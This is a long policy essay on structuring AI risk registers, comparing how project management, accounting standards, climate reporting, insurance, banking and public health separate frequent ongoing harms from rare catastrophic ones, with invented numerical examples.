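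Words for probability cause a further problem when a list mixes frequent harms with severe ones. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises older experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones. When events were equally common, people took the phrase to mean a higher probability if the consequences were more severe. "Unlikely" could therefore mean one thing beside a rise in fraud and another beside a biological attack, and it is hard to predict which would seem more probable. Official bodies also define the word differently. The IPCC uses "unlikely" for probabilities below 33%, NATO for 10–40% and British intelligence analysts for 25–35%.

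Wording can affect choices even when people understand it correctly. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 people in Britain lottery tickets that could win £2 and asked them the lowest price they would accept for the tickets. People who read that a win was "likely" named lower prices than people who read that it had a 75% chance, even if they translated the word accurately. The experiment tested gains, but risk registers list losses, and earlier research that the paper cites suggests that people may not dislike vague probabilities in the same way when they face losses.

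Printing numbers is therefore an easy improvement for possible future events, but it helps much less with ongoing harms, because there is little doubt that they are happening.

### Steady losses and one-off losses

A more direct test would compare a continuing loss with a possible one-off loss with the same expected value. For example, people could choose between losing £10 a month for five years and a 10% chance of losing £6,000 once during that time. Both have an expected loss of £600.

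Pighin (2023) used a related choice between a sure loss and a gamble. Writing the gamble's probability as "1 in 100" instead of, say, "5 in 500" could change which option people chose, even when one had a somewhat better expected value. The effect disappeared when that difference grew. The wording of a probability may therefore matter most when two risks are close in size, which is when officials most need help ranking them. But a single sure loss differs somewhat from an ongoing harm, which people experience repeatedly and can learn to prevent.

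Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, studied how people value the removal of unlikely but very large losses. They used each person's choices to estimate how that person weighs probabilities and how sensitive they are to losses. A strong aversion to one very large loss can be reasonable, as it can be for a government facing the infrastructure attack. An experiment would show a mistake only if people changed their choice when the wording changed but the losses stayed the same.

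### An experiment with an AI register

None of these experiments compared an AI register that mixes ongoing harms and possible events with one that separates them. A study could test this by asking each participant to divide £100 million among eight entries, four of each kind. Each entry would have a fixed expected loss over five years and a fixed benefit from each £10 million spent, so the researchers would know which allocation prevented the most harm.

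Participants would receive one of four versions at random:

| | Scores from 1 to 5 | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| One list | All eight entries, sorted by score | All eight entries, with expected losses |
| Two lists | The same scores, with the two kinds apart | The same losses, with the two kinds apart |

A study that compared only a mixed list of scores with separate lists of amounts could not show whether the separation or the units made the difference. Testing mixed and separate lists, each with scores and with amounts, would let researchers measure each effect. If the units changed people's spending but the number of lists did not, a single list of expected losses would be enough. Researchers would mainly measure the share of money that went to ongoing harms and the total loss that each allocation prevented.

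The instructions should not name any particular risk, since a few words shifted €3 million in the Irish study, and the lists should have no colours. Judging by the spread of answers in that study, about 250 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of three percentage points. Officials who already use registers should also take part, because they may read the grids differently from the public. An experiment would still leave out lobbying and departmental rivalry, so researchers should also compare real spending before and after a government separates its lists, as Britain did in 2023.

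## Fields that keep present problems and possible events in separate lists

Nobody has yet run that experiment on AI registers, but other fields have separated present problems from possible events for years. Project managers keep a log for each, accountants deduct some uncertain debts from profit and only describe others, and climate scientists report observed harm separately from projected harm. These fields draw the line in different places, and nearly all of them have trouble classifying slow trends.

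### Risk logs and issue logs

A project's risk log, or risk register, lists what may happen, and its issue log lists what already has. The UK government's *Teal Book*, its guidance on project delivery, defines an issue as an event that "has happened, was not planned and requires management action". The lexicon of the Project Management Institute, a professional body, describes an issue more widely, as a current condition or situation that may affect an objective (PMI, 2024). This suits AI better, because a biased recruitment tool is a condition with no obvious date on which it "happened". The *Teal Book*'s condition that an issue "was not planned" is also awkward, because a team that launched a system knowing that 1% of its letters would be wrong could argue that it had planned for the errors, so they are not an issue.

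Project managers keep two logs because risks and issues need different work. Piney (2012), in *Integrated project risk and issue management*, treats a risk as a situation, its likelihood and its impact, and points out that likelihood drops out once the situation is certain. There is then no point in trying to make the event less likely, so the manager can only change the situation or limit its effects. Managers also review the two logs at different intervals. In *Risks vs. issues*, Sankararajan and Shrivastava (2012) compare their own habits as project managers. Sankararajan discusses issues almost every day and Shrivastava reviews them every week, but on a project of three to six months Shrivastava reviews risks only about once a month.

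Suppose a benefits office runs a chatbot on a model that its supplier may withdraw. The table follows that entry through both logs.

| What happens | Risk log | Issue log |
|---|---|---|
| In January, the office learns that the supplier may withdraw the model | The head of digital services takes ownership and tests a second model | No entry |
| In May, the supplier switches the model off | The manager closes the risk but keeps it on file, with the date and reason | The manager opens an issue, and the same owner now has to restore the service |
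| The office decides to use the second model | The manager opens new risks: the second model may give worse advice or cost more | The owner asks for a change to the project's plan and budget |
| In June, the chatbot works again | The new risks stay open | The manager closes the issue and records what the team learned |

The UK government's Teal Book tells managers to close a risk once it has happened. Shrivastava keeps the same owner when a risk becomes an issue, which makes sense because that person has already thought about the problem. Sankararajan suggests checking what share of issues the team had first listed as risks. If a department dealt with 40 AI issues in a year and only 10 had ever been on its risk log, the log had missed three-quarters of them.

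The supplier might instead give two months' notice. The University of Exeter's *Risks versus Issues* counts an event that will definitely occur as an issue. One definition in *Issue (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, also covers a problem that is certain but still in the future. By either definition, next year's AI-enabled fraud is already an issue, although none of it has happened.

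PRINCE2, a project method that began in the British government, now separates issues from risks much less sharply. In *PRINCE2 7 Issues*, Bigelow, a co-author of the current edition, gives its definition of an issue as "anything that could affect the project", which includes concerns and requests for changes. Bigelow wants people to raise problems early, before anyone knows whether they matter. That is a good aim when talking with staff, but in an AI register the definition would cover both everyday fraud and loss of control. Under *Issue Register* (2016), a template from the 2009 edition, managers avoid this mixing by transferring any entry that turns out to be a risk.

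### Issues that nobody escalates

Moving a harm to another list can make it easier to forget. Piney says that projects often fail to treat a risk once it occurs, and criticises professional standards under which the risk manager's job ends at that point. If a department takes AI-enabled fraud off its risk log because the fraud is now certain, a board that reads only that log will stop hearing about the fraud when the harm begins.

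The Teal Book's remedy is an "issue tolerance", a level above which the owner must take the problem to someone more senior. Managers can set one for a single issue or for all issues of the same type combined. AI systems need the second kind, because a thousand wrong letters about people's benefits should be reported to a board, even though a single one rarely would be. The UK government's Orange Book also tells boards to agree in advance what should trigger an urgent report of a significant issue.

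Slow trends fit neither log well, because a gradual rise in fraud doesn't occur on a particular day. The Teal Book describes risks that come from things that vary over time, such as inflation, and recommends that teams record their assumptions and agree a trigger point for action. A bank could assume that fraud losses will grow by 8% a year and commit to new checks if growth exceeds 15% for two quarters running.

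Piney notes that a closed project has no issues by definition, because nothing can affect its success any more. But its AI system may stay in use for another ten years, so someone outside the project has to take over the unresolved problems. Piney therefore recommends reviewing them at closure.

### Rewriting "AI outputs are biased"

The entry "AI outputs are biased" could describe an issue, a risk or both. A hypothetical employer uses a screening tool that rejects 30% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men. If 2,000 qualified women apply each year, about 200 of them miss an interview because of the ten-point gap. The employer is also considering the same model for promotions, for which 400 qualified women are eligible each year. With the same gap, about 40 of them would miss a promotion interview.

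| | Issue | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The tool learned from past hiring decisions and rejects qualified women more often than qualified men | Because managers want one system for all staff decisions, the bias may spread to promotions |
| Likelihood | None needed | 30% within 12 months |
| Size | About 200 women a year, with the trend | About 40 women a year if it happens |
| Owner | Head of recruitment | Head of staff development |
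| Action | Review the rejected applications, then correct or withdraw the tool | Test the model on past promotions before anyone approves it |
| When to tell the board | The gap is still above five points after two months | Someone proposes a launch without the test |
| When to close it | The gap stays below one point for six months | The employer rejects the idea, or the bias reaches promotions and becomes a second issue |

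The single entry would probably have had a likelihood score of 5, which would hide that the employer can still prevent the second harm completely by running one test. Correcting the tool may also create a new risk, because an adjustment that helps women could worsen the results for older applicants.

### Provisions and contingent liabilities

Accountants separate uncertain debts into three groups under IAS 37, an international accounting standard that companies in many countries must follow. A company records a *provision* if a past event has left it with an obligation, it will more likely than not have to pay, and it can estimate the amount reliably. The provision counts as a debt and reduces the year's profit. According to ICAEW, a British accountants' institute, the company measures it as the best estimate of what settling the obligation would take at the reporting date. If payment is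 possible but no more likely than not, or the amount can't be estimated reliably, the company has a *contingent liability*, which it describes in the notes to its accounts without deducting anything. If the possibility of payment is remote, the company doesn't have to mention the obligation.

The separation protects investors from misleading accounts. A company that ignored probable debts would look richer than it was, while one that could deduct any loss it feared could hide profits in a good year and report them in a bad one.

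The next table applies the rules to invented lawsuits against an AI company.

| Situation | Chance of paying | Treatment under IAS 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors have sued over copied books, and the likely cost is £20 million | 70% | Provision of £20 million |
| Families have sued over a chatbot's advice, and losing would cost £200 million | 20% | Description in the notes, no provision |
| A competitor has filed a very weak claim | Remote | Nothing |
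| The company copied photographs last year, and nobody has sued yet, but the likely cost is £5 million | 60% | Provision of £5 million |
| The company fears lawsuits over a product it will launch next year | 40% | Nothing, because there is no past event |

Whether anyone has sued therefore matters less than whether the company has already done the thing it may have to pay for. Companies also reassess entries at every reporting date and can move them between groups. A company under IAS 37 might at first only describe a lawsuit brought by authors, but it would have to record the debt once it agreed to a settlement like Anthropic's $1.5 billion one. Many American companies follow a US rule that has three similar levels but defines "probable" more strictly.

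The jump from nothing to a full provision is the system's main weakness. The families' lawsuit has an expected loss of £40 million, nearly three times the authors' £14 million, but adds nothing to the company's recorded debts. A £100 million claim could add nothing if managers estimate a 49% chance of losing and £100 million if they estimate 51%, which gives them a reason to choose the lower estimate. The company should disclose such claims in the notes, but in extremely rare cases the standard lets it withhold details that would seriously damage its position in a dispute.

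IAS 37 handles frequent small debts better. Suppose a retailer's chatbot wrongly refuses refunds to 10,000 customers, each of whom has a 5% chance of claiming £300. No single claim is probable, but the company must consider similar obligations together, and it is almost certain to pay some of them, so it records the expected total of £150,000. This method would also suit the bias issue and many other ongoing harms, since a register could show one total for the whole group.

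IAS 37 limits provisions to obligations that exist at the reporting date and doesn't allow them for future operating losses. A bank can record the refunds it owes for last month's cloned-voice fraud but not the refunds it expects to owe for next year's, however certain they are. A register that copied this rule would show only harm already done. It would also leave out victims with no legal claim, since the accounts record only what the company owes.

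### Proposed changes to IAS 37

In November 2024, the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the standard, proposed changes to it. The board was still discussing them on 18 November 2026, so the rules above remain in force.

The main change in the IFRS Foundation's *Provisions—Targeted Improvements* (2026) splits the test for a past event into three conditions. The company must have an obligation that it can't in practice avoid, the obligation must be to hand over something of value, and it must result from something the company has already done or received. Companies would therefore record some provisions earlier.

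Forvis Mazars' *Targeted improvements to IAS 37* gives the example of a tax on revenue that applies only above a threshold. Suppose a country taxes all the revenue of any company that earns more than £50 million a year, and a company that has earned £30 million by June is sure to pass that level. Currently, the company records nothing until it reaches £50 million, but under the proposal it would build up a provision for the tax through the year. A register could treat a threshold for fraud in much the same way, by showing how far fraud has already risen towards it.

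The changes would probably matter less for lawsuits. The board has also proposed a rule on which costs to include in a provision, but in December 2025 it limited the rule to obligations to provide goods or services, so the rule would not determine whether a company should add its legal fees to a provision for a cash settlement.

### Observed impacts and projected climate risks

The IPCC's 2022 report on the impacts of climate change covers observed impacts and projected risks in separate parts. It defines a risk as the potential for harm, and an impact as the consequence of a risk that has become real. The two need different evidence. Scientists establish an observed impact by detecting a change and then working out how far climate change caused it, rather than something else such as new building on a flood plain. To project a risk, they have to make assumptions about future warming, who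 will be exposed and how well people will adapt.

The IPCC rates its confidence in its findings from very low to very high, based on the quality and agreement of the evidence. For example, it has very high confidence that extreme heat has caused deaths and illness in every region. This rating is about cause, not the likelihood of heat deaths, which happen every year.

AI registers could adopt this practice directly. For example, a register could give the FBI's figure for AI-related fraud losses and add "medium confidence that AI caused most of these losses". But multiplying the confidence level by the impact would be a mistake, because weak evidence about a harm doesn't make the harm smaller.

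The IPCC shows present impacts and possible future risks together in diagrams known as "burning embers". Each diagram is a vertical bar that changes colour as global temperature rises. The colour for moderate risk begins where scientists can detect impacts and attribute them to climate change with at least medium confidence, and the colours above it show high and very high risk. AI has no measure as useful as global temperature for putting present and future harms on one scale. The computing power used in training may give some indication of the risk of loss of control, but fraud depends more on how cheap voice cloning is and how many criminals use it.

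Damage is also easier to attribute in places with good records. A region with few weather stations and few researchers may suffer badly even though nobody can confidently attribute the damage. AI incident databases have the same gap, so a register should record whether a lack of evidence means that people looked for harm and found none, or that nobody looked.

### Acute and chronic risks in company reports

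IFRS S2, an international standard for climate disclosure, divides the physical risks to companies into acute and chronic. Acute risks come from events such as storms, floods and heatwaves, and chronic risks come from longer-term shifts such as changing rainfall and rising seas. Like the UK's split of national risks, this division doesn't show whether a harm has already begun. It is still useful for planning, because a port needs an evacuation plan for a storm and a building programme for a rising sea.

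Another part of IFRS S2 comes closer to separating ongoing harms from possible events. It requires companies to report how climate risks affected their finances this year and, separately, how they expect those effects to change over the short, medium and long term. The port would report £3 million of flood damage as a current effect and the cost of higher sea walls as an anticipated one. An AI register could have a column for current effects and another for anticipated effects. Fraud would have figures in both, while a large AI-assisted blackout would have zero under current effects and an estimate under anticipated effects.

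Gradual harms can still be missing from these reports. A company may omit figures if it can't separate the effect of climate from other causes, or if the estimate would be too uncertain to be useful. If a warehouse's cooling costs rise by 3% a year, the company may just record them as electricity. It could likewise record the hours that staff spend correcting an AI system's mistakes as ordinary wages, unless someone measures them from the start.

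Slow trends can also affect a company's accounts through provisions. EY's *IASB issues Disclosures about Uncertainties in Financial Statements* describes new examples that use climate scenarios to show companies how to report uncertainty, including about the cost of dismantling plants and restoring sites. At a discount rate of 4%, a £100 million clean-up in 2050 is worth about £39 million in 2026, but if the plant has to close in 2035, the figure is about £70 million. The company's debt has then grown by £31 million without any sudden event, because a trend has moved faster than it expected.

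### A separate process for emerging risks

The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* separates risks by how well governments understand them. Its definition covers sudden events, gradual ones and "steady-state" risks such as organised crime, if they are nationally significant and either new or changing under unfamiliar conditions. AI-enabled fraud qualifies as an old crime in new conditions, and loss of control qualifies as a new risk. The OECD's vocabulary for AI incidents classifies events by whether harm has occurred, but this framework can include a risk whether or not it has already caused harm.

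Emerging risks have a separate process because familiar risks usually have a responsible department, past data and a plan, while new ones often have none of these. In the framework's seven steps, governments identify emerging risks, assess them and share the information, look for gaps in their ability to manage them, recommend actions, run exercises, write adaptable plans, and put the recommendations into policy and budgets. The last step links the emerging list to ordinary government, and the four countries in the OECD's study had some of their clearest problems there.

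| Country | What the OECD found working | What was missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | One national assessment binds every ministry, and exercises lead to changes in plans | Matching resources to recommendations |
| Ireland | Two national assessments draw on experts and the public, and each risk has a lead department | Regular exercises for emerging risks, and checks on whether departments act |
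| Korea | A permanent centre looks for new hazards, and national drills include electric vehicle fires and crowd disasters | A common method for ranking recommendations, and compulsory follow-up |
| United States | Agencies study future risks in their own fields and are testing shared assessments | A direct route from assessments to strategy and budgets |

A better list of risks may not be enough. Ireland has two ways of finding emerging risks, but the OECD found no regular exercises to test whether it could respond to them. The study rated procedures, using documents, a questionnaire and interviews with officials, so it can't show that countries with higher ratings suffer less harm.

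The OECD's expert group on AI reduced 36 potential future risks to ten priorities. Members rated each risk for importance and "actionability", meaning how much anyone can do about it. They therefore did not have to estimate the probability of a harm that is already happening, but the final list still mixes ongoing harms with possible future events. One entry covers "minor to serious AI incidents and disasters in critical systems", which would include both a hospital's daily software errors and a national blackout.

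Korea's drills are probably the easiest part to copy for AI. A government can rehearse losing control of an AI system without agreeing on how likely that is, and the rehearsal would show who has the authority to shut the system down. AI-enabled fraud needs a permanent team, because officials already see it every day. It should stay on the emerging list only until a set date, by which that team takes over the entry, its budget and its figures. Otherwise it could still be listed as "emerging" in 2035, with a new assessment every year and nobody in charge of reducing it.

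## Fields that measure frequent losses and rare disasters in one unit

Insurers, bank regulators and health researchers also deal with losses that occur every day and disasters that may never happen. Like accountants, they often use different methods for the two, but they then express both as an amount per year, in pounds, deaths or years of healthy life, so that they can add or compare them.

### How insurers combine small losses with catastrophes

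Insurers call frequent, fairly small losses *attritional*. A car insurer pays for thousands of dented doors every year, so its past claims are a good guide to next year's costs. Actuaries Digital's *Catastrophe vs standard loss modelling* (2022) explains that general insurers usually look for patterns in past losses and assume a distribution for how often claims arrive (frequency) and how large they are (severity).

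Past claims include too few catastrophes for insurers to estimate future catastrophe losses from them, so insurers simulate storms or earthquakes on a map and estimate the damage each would do.

The invented example of AI-enabled fraud and an attack on infrastructure shows how the two kinds of model fit together. Over the five years, fraud costs an average of about £0.6 billion a year, in roughly 30,000 cases of £20,000. The attack has a 2% chance of happening in any one year and would cost £50 billion. An analyst could combine them like this:

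- draw a number of fraud cases for one imaginary year, and a size for each case
- draw at random whether the attack happens, with a 2% chance that it does
- add up the year's losses
- repeat this for 10,000 imaginary years and sort the totals from largest to smallest

The mean of the 10,000 totals, called the *average annual loss*, is about £1.6 billion, with £0.6 billion from fraud and £1 billion from the attack. The sorted totals give an *exceedance curve*, which shows the chance that a year's losses exceed each amount. About 200 of the imaginary years include an attack, and these years have the largest totals. The hundredth-largest total, about £50.6 billion, is the "1-in-100-year loss", the amount that losses reach or exceed in 1% of years.

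Insurers draw two versions of this curve, according to *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021). The "occurrence" curve shows the largest single loss in a year, and the "aggregate" curve shows the year's total. The paper proves that the two are almost the same when a second loss in the same year is very unlikely. That is true of the attack, since the chance of two in one year is about 0.02%. For fraud the curves are far apart, because even a very large case is a tiny part of £0.6 billion. Insurers name and plot the two measures separately, so they avoid the register's confusion between the loss from one case and the total.

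### What a single score leaves out

The table compares fraud and the attack on three measures.

| Measure | Fraud | Attack | Fraud's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical year | £0.6 billion | Nothing | 100% |
| Average annual loss | £0.6 billion | £1 billion | 37% |
| 1-in-100-year loss | £0.6 billion | £50 billion | 1% |

The attack causes no losses in 98 years out of 100, but it accounts for almost all of the loss in the 1-in-100 year. A police chief planning next year's work should therefore rank fraud first, while a finance minister deciding how much the country could need to borrow in an emergency should rank the attack first. A register that gives each entry a single score can produce only one of these rankings.

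An ongoing harm can appear on an exceedance curve as its starting point, the amount that losses should reach every year. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals FAQs about Average Annual Loss* calls this amount the one-year return period loss and distinguishes it from the average annual loss, which is always higher. In the example, it is the £0.6 billion lost to fraud. If fraud doubles, the starting point of the curve doubles too, but the likelihood score does not.

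The average can't replace the whole curve. Suppose instead that each year there is a 1.2% chance of a £10 billion attack, a 0.6% chance of a £50 billion one and a 0.2% chance of a £290 billion one. The chance of an attack is still 2% and the average loss is still £1 billion a year. But the 1-in-100-year loss falls from £50.6 billion to £10.6 billion, and the 1-in-1,000-year loss rises to £290.6 billion. A country that could survive a £50 billion attack might not survive a £290 billion one.

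Most insurers and governments face many risks at once, which narrows the gap between an average year and a bad one. The modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated the average annual loss from natural catastrophes and terrorism worldwide at $72.6 billion and the 1-in-100-year loss at $231.5 billion, about three times as much (Insurance Journal, 2015). In the example, the 1-in-100-year loss is 32 times the average because there is only one kind of disaster.

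### How banks pay for routine and exceptional losses

Banks separate losses by how they will pay for them. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, describes the principle for loans in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). Every year, some borrowers fail to repay. The average loss a bank can forecast is its *expected loss*, which it treats as a cost of doing business and covers through the interest it charges and through provisions. Losses above that level are *unexpected losses*. The bank knows they will occur occasionally, but not when or how large they will be, so it holds capital to absorb them.

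The same division applies to *operational losses*, which include fraud, hacking, system failures and discrimination claims. Suppose a bank expects to lose £100 million a year in these ways and has a 0.1% chance of losing more than £1.5 billion. It could pay the £100 million out of income and hold £1.4 billion of capital for a very bad year. The 0.1% comes from the Basel Committee's former rules for banks that used their own models, the *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, which set a standard comparable to covering losses in 99.9% of years.

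A bank could leave expected losses out of its capital only if it showed that it had covered them in another way. The Basel Committee's *The treatment of expected losses by banks using the AMA* (2005) says that losses not covered by capital or provisions must be "highly predictable and reasonably stable". Losses that are certain to occur can still fail this test. If fraud grows by 20% a year, for example, it costs about twice as much in the fifth year as in the first, so a bank that budgeted the same amount every year would run short.

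Capital rules based on a percentile can also miss very rare disasters. A 0.05% yearly chance of losing £1 trillion adds £0.5 billion to the average annual loss but nothing to the 1-in-1,000-year loss, because such a loss is expected less than once in 1,000 years. These rules could therefore leave out the main concern of people who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely but would be enormous.

Banks also had trouble with the modelling itself. The supervisors noted in 2005 that most banks' records covered short periods and included few or no severe losses. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) said that the models were complex and that banks' methods varied too much to compare the results. The committee replaced the models with a common formula, set out in its *Standardised approach*, based on the size of a bank's business and, for larger banks,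 its average losses over the previous ten years. National supervisors may exclude past losses from the formula.

A ten-year average would be slow to reflect rising losses from AI. If a bank lost nothing to AI-enabled fraud for six years, then lost £100 million, £200 million, £300 million and £400 million over the next four, its average would be £100 million, a quarter of the latest year's loss. The formula also normally leaves out events that cost a bank less than €20,000. British victims of authorised payment fraud lost an average of about £2,300 per case in 2025, so many refunds could fall below the limit unless the bank grouped related cases.

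### Small floods, large floods and droughts

The UN's disaster office, UNDRR, uses a similar pair of terms for natural hazards. *Extensive disaster risk* (2017) is the risk of frequent, low-severity events, such as local floods and landslides. *Intensive disaster risk* (2017) is the risk of severe disasters that happen less often, such as major earthquakes.

Losses from extensive risk are easy to miss because they are spread over many events. UNISDR's *Progress in achieving the global targets of the Sendai Framework*, published under the office's former name, attributes 68.5% of economic losses from disasters between 2005 and 2017 to extensive risk, though intensive risk accounted for most of the deaths. For a single hazard, extensive risk can also cause most of the deaths. PreventionWeb's *Intensive and extensive risk* describes an analysis of 30 countries with high flood mortality, in which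 extensive floods killed an average of 40 people and intensive floods 6,200. Extensive floods still caused about 70% of flood deaths, which implies roughly 360 extensive floods for every intensive one.

Extensive and intensive disasters have no agreed boundary. A UN guide from 2015 counts a disaster as extensive if it kills fewer than 30 people and destroys fewer than 600 houses. The "extensive" events in the 30-country analysis typically killed 40 people, but a flood with that many deaths would be intensive under the guide. An AI register that separated small incidents from catastrophes would have the same problem, but the boundary would matter less if officials could add up the losses on both sides of it.

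Disaster policy uses average annual loss to measure frequent losses and rare disasters in one unit. UNDRR (2025) puts it at $388 billion worldwide for floods, large and small. PreventionWeb says that governments usually get better value by reducing extensive risk (frequent, smaller losses) and paying for the remaining losses themselves, while insuring intensive risk (rare, severe losses) up to a limit. For example, a city would improve its drains to deal with the floods that come every spring and buy insurance for a flood that might come once a century. This resembles how a bank covers expected losses from income and unexpected ones from capital, except that the city can also reduce the frequent losses.

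A government's finances determine how large a loss it can absorb. UNDRR describes modelling in which 61 vulnerable countries could expect, at least once every ten years, a disaster that would leave them unable to meet their debt obligations. Another 54 countries could expect one only about once every 50 years. A register that records an attack costing £50 billion should therefore also record how much the country could pay without cutting other services.

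Slow harms are much harder to include in an average annual loss. UNDRR says that droughts cost an estimated $307 billion a year, but that there is still no robust figure for average annual drought loss across all sectors. Many of the effects are indirect, and it can be unclear when a drought starts and ends. The gradual loss of trust that may come from AI-generated falsehoods has both problems, and it also has no physical measure comparable to hectares of failed crops.

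### Healthy years lost and average pandemic deaths

Public health researchers can compare deaths with illness by measuring both in years of healthy life lost. Bhutta (2025), in *Global Burden of Disease 2023*, credits the Global Burden of Disease study with developing the *disability-adjusted life year*. This measure adds the years people lose by dying early to the healthy years they lose through disability. To calculate the years lost through disability, researchers multiply how long a condition lasts by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death).

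Suppose a faulty medical chatbot causes five deaths among people who would each have lived another 40 years. It also leaves 1,000 people in pain for six months, and the pain has a weight of 0.3. The deaths account for a loss of 200 healthy years and the pain for 150, for a total of 350.

The method can cover a wide range of harms. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 204 countries and territories between 1990 and 2023. But an estimate for one year describes only that year, so it gives little information about a pandemic that might start in the next.

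Pandemic researchers need something closer to an insurer's catastrophe model. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) uses simulated outbreaks to estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. The Center for Global Development acknowledges that this figure may seem too high, since deaths in a typical year would be much lower. A few enormous outbreaks raise the average, as the attack does in the invented example.

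Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3%. Over five years that is about 10–14%, which falls within the UK's range for "disease X", although the two scenarios aren't identical. If each of the average 2.5 million deaths a year meant the loss of 20 healthy years, the average yearly loss from pandemics would be 50 million healthy years. Officials could compare that number with the burden of an everyday disease, provided they labelled the disease figure as an estimate of what happened and the pandemic figure as an average over many possible futures.

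Estimates of average annual losses depend heavily on how analysts treat the rarest events, even for pandemics, which have a centuries-long record. The National Academies' *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016) estimated economic losses from pandemics at more than $60 billion a year, twice the World Bank's $30 billion, because its model allowed for rarer and more extreme outcomes. It also gave a 10% chance that losses this century would average more than $120 billion a year.

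### What reinsurers told the UK's reviewers

When the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the UK's national risk assessment in 2021, it also heard from specialists in insurance and reinsurance (insurance for insurers). According to the Royal Geographical Society's summary of the discussion, Emma Watkins of Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, said the industry had concentrated on a single worst case 20 years earlier but now looked at losses across a whole range of probabilities. The British assessment still builds each entry around one severe scenario, so it lacks the range of losses and probabilities an insurer would want.

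Raveem Ismail, an underwriter, described three ways to estimate losses. An insurer can add up everything it could lose, whatever the probability. It can calculate the average loss for the coming year. Or, if it can't model the loss fully, it can use scenarios to work out how much it has at stake. Scenarios seem the most useful method for loss of control of an AI system. A government could find out which hospitals, power companies and payment systems rely on the same AI model, and what would stop working if they had to switch it off, before anyone agreed on how likely that was.

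The participants also said that sudden risks could not be disentangled from chronic ones, since insurers already have to price in the present effects of climate change. This fits the Academy's advice to assess the two separately but keep them linked. It fits less well with a list of chronic risks that contains no numbers, because an insurer needs to know how much a trend has changed the chance of a disaster.

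Insurance has weaknesses as a model for governments. Policies usually last a year, and Ismail described a cycle in which prices fall while no disaster happens and rise after one does. A wrong estimate may cost an insurer money, but a government's could affect the whole economy. Scenarios can also become "fossilised" when people repeat them to satisfy a rule instead of asking what has changed.

### Thin data and fast change in AI

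The insurers' methods should work fairly well for common AI errors. Car accidents are frequent enough for insurers to price policies very finely, according to the Royal Geographical Society's summary. An insurer covering mistakes by customer service chatbots could learn from claims in much the same way, at least while the chatbots and their uses stayed similar.

The attack is much harder to price because the result depends on one uncertain number.

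| Attack's yearly chance | Average annual loss, with fraud | 1-in-100-year loss, with fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | £0.85 billion | £0.6 billion |
| 2% | £1.6 billion | £50.6 billion |
| 4% | £2.6 billion | £50.6 billion |

If the chance of the attack is 0.5%, the attack no longer affects the 1-in-100-year loss, and fraud has the higher average loss. Experts could easily disagree by that much. The 1-in-100-year figure also jumps when the estimated chance passes 1%. Officials should therefore see results for several plausible probabilities, or a jump caused by a small change in the estimate will look like new evidence about the attack.

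Insurers face this difficulty with cyberattacks and terrorism, where losses depend on what people decide to do. According to the Royal Geographical Society, insurers add expert judgement, which the industry and its regulators expect them to record, test and challenge. Murray and colleagues' models of AI-assisted cyberattacks also rely partly on experts, and are among the closest attempts to model AI risks the way catastrophe modellers model storms. The expected annual loss from such a model would be useful in a register, but officials would also need to know the chance of much larger losses and the model's assumptions.

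AI also changes faster than most natural hazards. UNDRR expects average annual losses to infrastructure from river floods to rise by 5–13% by 2050, depending on emissions. In the invented example, fraud grows by 13% in about eight months. A "1-in-100-year" AI loss can therefore only mean a loss with a 1% chance in the coming year, and that estimate may need revising whenever a much more capable model comes out.

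### Failures that happen together

Averaging works best when losses are independent. The Basel Committee's note on loans explains that in a large portfolio of small loans, the problems of individual borrowers tend to cancel out, but a recession affects many borrowers at once. AI failures could also affect many companies at once, because thousands of them may use the same underlying model.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% chance of losing £1 million in a year through an AI failure. The average annual loss is £20 million. If the failures are independent, the 1-in-100-year loss is about £31 million. If every company uses the same model and the failures all happen together, the average is still £20 million, but the 1-in-100-year loss is £1 billion. A register that gave each company its own row would show 1,000 identical small risks in both cases.

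Most real portfolios would fall between these extremes, since companies use models in different ways and can switch suppliers. The insurer could also limit its total payout, but the companies would then have to bear the losses above that limit, or the government might cover them as an insurer of last resort.

Fixing frequent failures can make rare ones worse. PreventionWeb warns that protecting land against a 1-in-20-year flood may encourage people to build there, which increases the damage from a 1-in-200-year flood. If a benefits office cuts its AI system's error rate from 1% to 0.1%, managers may reasonably remove some of the staff who check the system's letters. A fault that affects every letter could then go unnoticed for longer. The office should record the fall in everyday errors and the greater damage from such a fault as separate effects of the same change.

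### Harms without a common unit

Some harms are hard to express in any single unit. A person who is wrongfully arrested loses time and income, but those amounts don't measure the violation of their rights. Researchers could assign weights to these harms, as health researchers do for disabilities, but any total would depend mainly on the weights, and people disagree far more about what a fair election is worth than about whether blindness is worse than a sprained ankle.

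Even money can be a misleading measure of harm. UNISDR points out that richer households lose more in disasters because they own more, and that the share of income or assets lost matters more than the amount. A £20,000 voice-cloning scam could take a pensioner's entire savings but barely affect a wealthy investor.

Catastrophe modellers sometimes use more than one unit. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* draws separate curves for the deaths and the costs of American hurricanes. The hurricane that struck Galveston in 1900 was the deadliest, with at least 8,000 deaths, while Hurricane Katrina in 2005 cost at least $108 billion and ranked third for deaths. An AI register could likewise keep separate figures for money, deaths and people wrongly refused a job or a benefit, with each figure given for an average year and a very bad one. For a fabricated recording that overturns an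 election, it could give the probability per election and describe the damage in words.
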